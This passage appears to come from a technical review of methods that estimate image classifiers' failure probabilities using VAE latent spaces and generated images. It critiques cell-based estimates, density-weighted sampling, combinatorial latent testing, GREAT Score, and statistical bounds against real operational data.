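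The gap between the last column and the test error is more worrying. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample from the profile. If the test images are part of that sample, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same failure probability. With 10,000 test images, the CIFAR-10 error rate of 8.5% should be accurate to within about half a point, yet the cell method gives 23.4%. On the sparse points, the method gives a tenth of the test error. Zhao, Huang and colleagues interpret these gaps as extra information about robustness, but they may be errors in the method. The vote in empty cells may be lowering the estimate for the points, and poor decoded images may be raising it for CIFAR-10.

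For images, the cells lie in the latent space of a VAE, with codes of 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. A cell's failure rate is the average failure rate within small pixel balls around images from that cell. Errors can be very rare in such a ball, so the experiments use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in ten billion becomes ten steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and a few thousand samples can estimate each step.

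Even so, nobody can test every cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues test only the most probable ones, because each test takes 0.43 seconds and the 170,000 MNIST cells take about 20 hours. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, say, 99% of the profile, and assigning the rest a worst-case failure rate. That could take a very long time. If the MNIST codes followed a standard Gaussian, the 170,000 densest cells of width 0.1 would hold only about a millionth of the probability. These cells can cover much more only if the fitted profile has sharp peaks around individual images.

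### A version that samples the images

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replace the densest cells with a random sample. They encode and decode every image in the dataset and put a ball in pixel space around each result. They then pick k of these balls at random, measure the failure rate in each and average the rates, weighting each by the latent density at its image's code. k can be chosen to fit the available compute, and the variance of the estimate shrinks as k grows.

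The weights look like a mistake if the dataset comes from the profile, since common kinds of image then already supply more of the balls. Suppose 80% of images fall in one region with a failure rate of 1%, and 20% fall in a second region of the same size with a failure rate of 10%. The true failure probability is 2.8%. Weighting by density counts each region's frequency twice and gives 1.5%. The plain average, which Dong and colleagues report for comparison, is the better estimate in this case. For a balanced dataset, the right weight would be the density in use divided by the density in the dataset.

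Dong and colleagues apply the method to two robots. One is a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, in a water tank. The VAE compresses each of its images from nearly 200,000 colour values to eight numbers. The other is a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the wheeled robot, it reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

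A classifier's estimated failure probability is only one input to the safety argument. A fault tree, which traces how component failures combine, links a misclassified object to an event such as the vehicle coming too close to a wind turbine. Working backwards from an acceptable accident rate gives the highest failure probability the classifier can have. The authors suggest taking that accident rate from human divers and operators, but note that records of their performance are scarce.

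### Choosing tests by density

A latent density can also help a tester decide where to look for errors. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testing wastes effort on errors that hardly ever occur in use, and should look for errors that are relatively likely to occur.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, turn this into a procedure. They score each test image by multiplying its latent density by a quick-to-compute sign of weakness, and keep the images with the highest scores. One such sign is how close the classifier's output for the image is to its output for some image of another class. Its correlation with measured robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across five datasets. A genetic algorithm then searches for errors among small pixel changes to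 each chosen image. Once most of its candidates are errors, it also tries to make the changes less visible.

The chosen images had 3.5 to 12 times the latent density of random ones, as expected, because density was part of the selection score. An ordinary PGD attack on MNIST found errors from 79% of the chosen images, compared with 42% of random ones, which is better evidence that the selection works.

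Huang and colleagues search in pixel space because errors found by sampling the latent space were too far from the starting image. On MNIST, their average L-infinity distance from it was 0.56, above the 0.1 limit meant to keep the label unchanged, and some of the digits had clearly become other digits.

A tester can't report the 79% as a failure rate, because the selection is designed to favour weak spots. The ranking also depends on the autoencoder, because stretching one part of the latent space lowers the density there without changing how often images from that part occur.

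### Covering rare combinations

Selecting inputs by density leaves out unusual ones, which may cause the worst failures. CIT4DNN, a method by Dola, McDaniel, Dwyer and Soffa (2024), instead looks for diverse and rare inputs. It applies combinatorial interaction testing, an older technique for ordinary software, to the latent space of a VAE.

Combinatorial testing usually covers every combination of a few settings at a time rather than every combination of all the settings. Suppose a code has eight numbers, each divided into five intervals. There are 390,625 complete combinations but only 700 ways to choose two of the numbers and an interval for each. Each code covers 28 of these, so covering all 700 takes at least 25 tests, and a real design needs somewhat more.

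Covering every pair of intervals reaches combinations that random sampling tends to miss. If two extreme intervals each have a probability of 1% and are independent, they occur together on average once in 10,000 codes. A random sample of 3,000 codes would miss the pair about three times in four. But the decoder may handle codes with several extreme values badly. Covering every pair also doesn't show how often the classifier fails. For that, the tester would have to weight each test by the probability of what it represents, as in the cell method.

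*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that CIT4DNN doesn't target a model's weaknesses, so its rare inputs may not expose any. This objection is fair if the goal is to find many errors quickly, but it matters less if the goal is to check whether the tests have left out a whole kind of image.

### GREAT Score

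Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, average over generated images too, but they average a measure of pixel robustness instead of counting errors. For an image G(z) generated as class c, the score is

$$g = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(G(z)),\ 0\Big\}$$

where f_k is the classifier's output for class k, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the right class gets 0.7 and the next best 0.2, g is 0.63. If the classifier is wrong, g is 0. The GREAT Score is the average of g over random images. It takes one pass through the classifier per image and no attack, which made it 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks.

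Li and colleagues present g as a certified bound: no pixel change with an L2 norm below g can alter the answer. As stated, their theorem can't hold for every classifier. For example, a classifier could output 1 for class A whenever the first pixel is above 0.5, and 1 for class B otherwise. An image of class A whose first pixel is 0.51 would get g = 1.25, but a change of 0.01 could flip the answer. The formula does give a valid bound for a classifier whose outputs are averaged over Gaussian pixel noise with a standard deviation of 1, because that averaging limits how fast the outputs can change, but the procedure doesn't add such noise. In the experiments, the average score was below the average change found by an attack for all 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, but these had all been chosen because they were already somewhat robust.

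It is safer to treat the score as a quick way to rank classifiers. Li and colleagues compared its ranking with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on real test images, using rank correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

| Rankings compared on CIFAR-10 | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
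| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Calibration rescales the classifiers' outputs to make the score match the results of another attack on the same generated images as closely as possible. This loses the method's main advantage, which was that it didn't require running attacks. AutoAttack's rankings on generated and real images had a correlation of only 0.73, so part of the disagreement comes from the images. On ImageNet, the GREAT Score and RobustBench had a correlation of 0.8, but with only five classifiers, unrelated rankings would correlate at least that strongly about one time in 15.

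The paper also gives a formula for the number of images needed to estimate the true average to a given accuracy. At 95% confidence, an error below 0.1 requires about 32,000 images, while the 500 used in the experiments guarantee only an error below 0.8. That is too loose to distinguish the uncalibrated CIFAR-10 scores, which all lie between 0.11 and 0.58. But the formula is very conservative, and the ordinary standard error for 500 images is at most 0.03, small enough to separate many of the classifiers.

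The score needs only a classifier's outputs, so Li and colleagues could test six commercial services that predict gender from a face. All six scored lower on generated faces with glasses than on those without. BetaFace, for example, scored 0.55 with glasses and 0.97 without. The services may be less robust to glasses, but the generator may also draw glasses badly, and the "true" genders came from another classifier.

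### What 3,000 images without an error show

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability with a generator is to decode random codes and measure the classifier's error rate, which is one minus its latent generation accuracy. Suppose a tester decodes 3,000 random codes, all the images are valid tests, and the classifier gets every one right. If the classifier fails on such images with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.001, so the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 0.1%. A single error would raise the bound to about 0.16%. To claim a failure probability below one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million images without an error.

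The bound covers only images from the generator. Let Q be the generator's distribution, P the distribution of images in use and F the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set A, and F is one such set. So

$$|P(F)-Q(F)| \;\le\; \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

$$P(F) \;\le\; Q(F)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; 0.001+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

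with 95% confidence in the last step. For example, suppose 2% of the images in use show snow, and the generator never draws snow. A classifier that fails on all of them has a failure rate of at least 2%, twenty times the bound from the generated images. Decoding more images doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of Q(F) more precise.

The total variation distance is very hard to measure. A tester can show that it is large by training a second network to tell real images from generated ones. If that network is right 75% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. But the tester needs an upper limit on the distance, and a network that can't tell the images apart doesn't provide one, because a better network might be able to. FID doesn't provide one either, since two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ.

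For many decoders the total variation distance may be 1, its largest possible value. The images that a PIONEER decoder can produce form only a thin surface in pixel space. If real photographs contain even slight camera noise in every pixel, practically none of them lie exactly on that surface. The set of decodable images then has probability 1 under Q and 0 under P, and the inequality allows any failure rate. Total variation does not measure how close a photograph is to its nearest decoded image. A useful bound would have to account for this closeness and assume that the classifier treats the two alike, which is a strong assumption because tiny pixel changes can fool the network.

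### Checking the estimate against real images

A tester with labelled images from actual use can avoid this gap. If the classifier gets all 3,000 images in a random sample right, the 0.1% bound applies to the conditions in which they were taken. Labelling the images takes work, which *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reduces by selecting a small subset to label. The subset's outputs from the classifier's last hidden layer must be distributed like those of the full collection, so that the subset can represent it.

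The cell method could use real images in a similar way. The share of unlabelled images from the classifier's actual use that fall in each cell would estimate that cell's probability, and people would label a few images from each cell to estimate its failure rate. They would label more from the cells that contribute most to the total failure rate, like the snowy nights. The autoencoder would only sort the images into groups, so a poor one would make the groups less useful but couldn't produce false errors, because every tested image would be a real photograph.

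Labelled images from a later period can show whether any of these estimates is right. If a method produces 97.5% upper bounds on the failure rates of 40 classifiers or deployments, the failure rate later measured on enough images should exceed the bound in at most about one case. If it exceeds the bound in ten, the bounds are too low.
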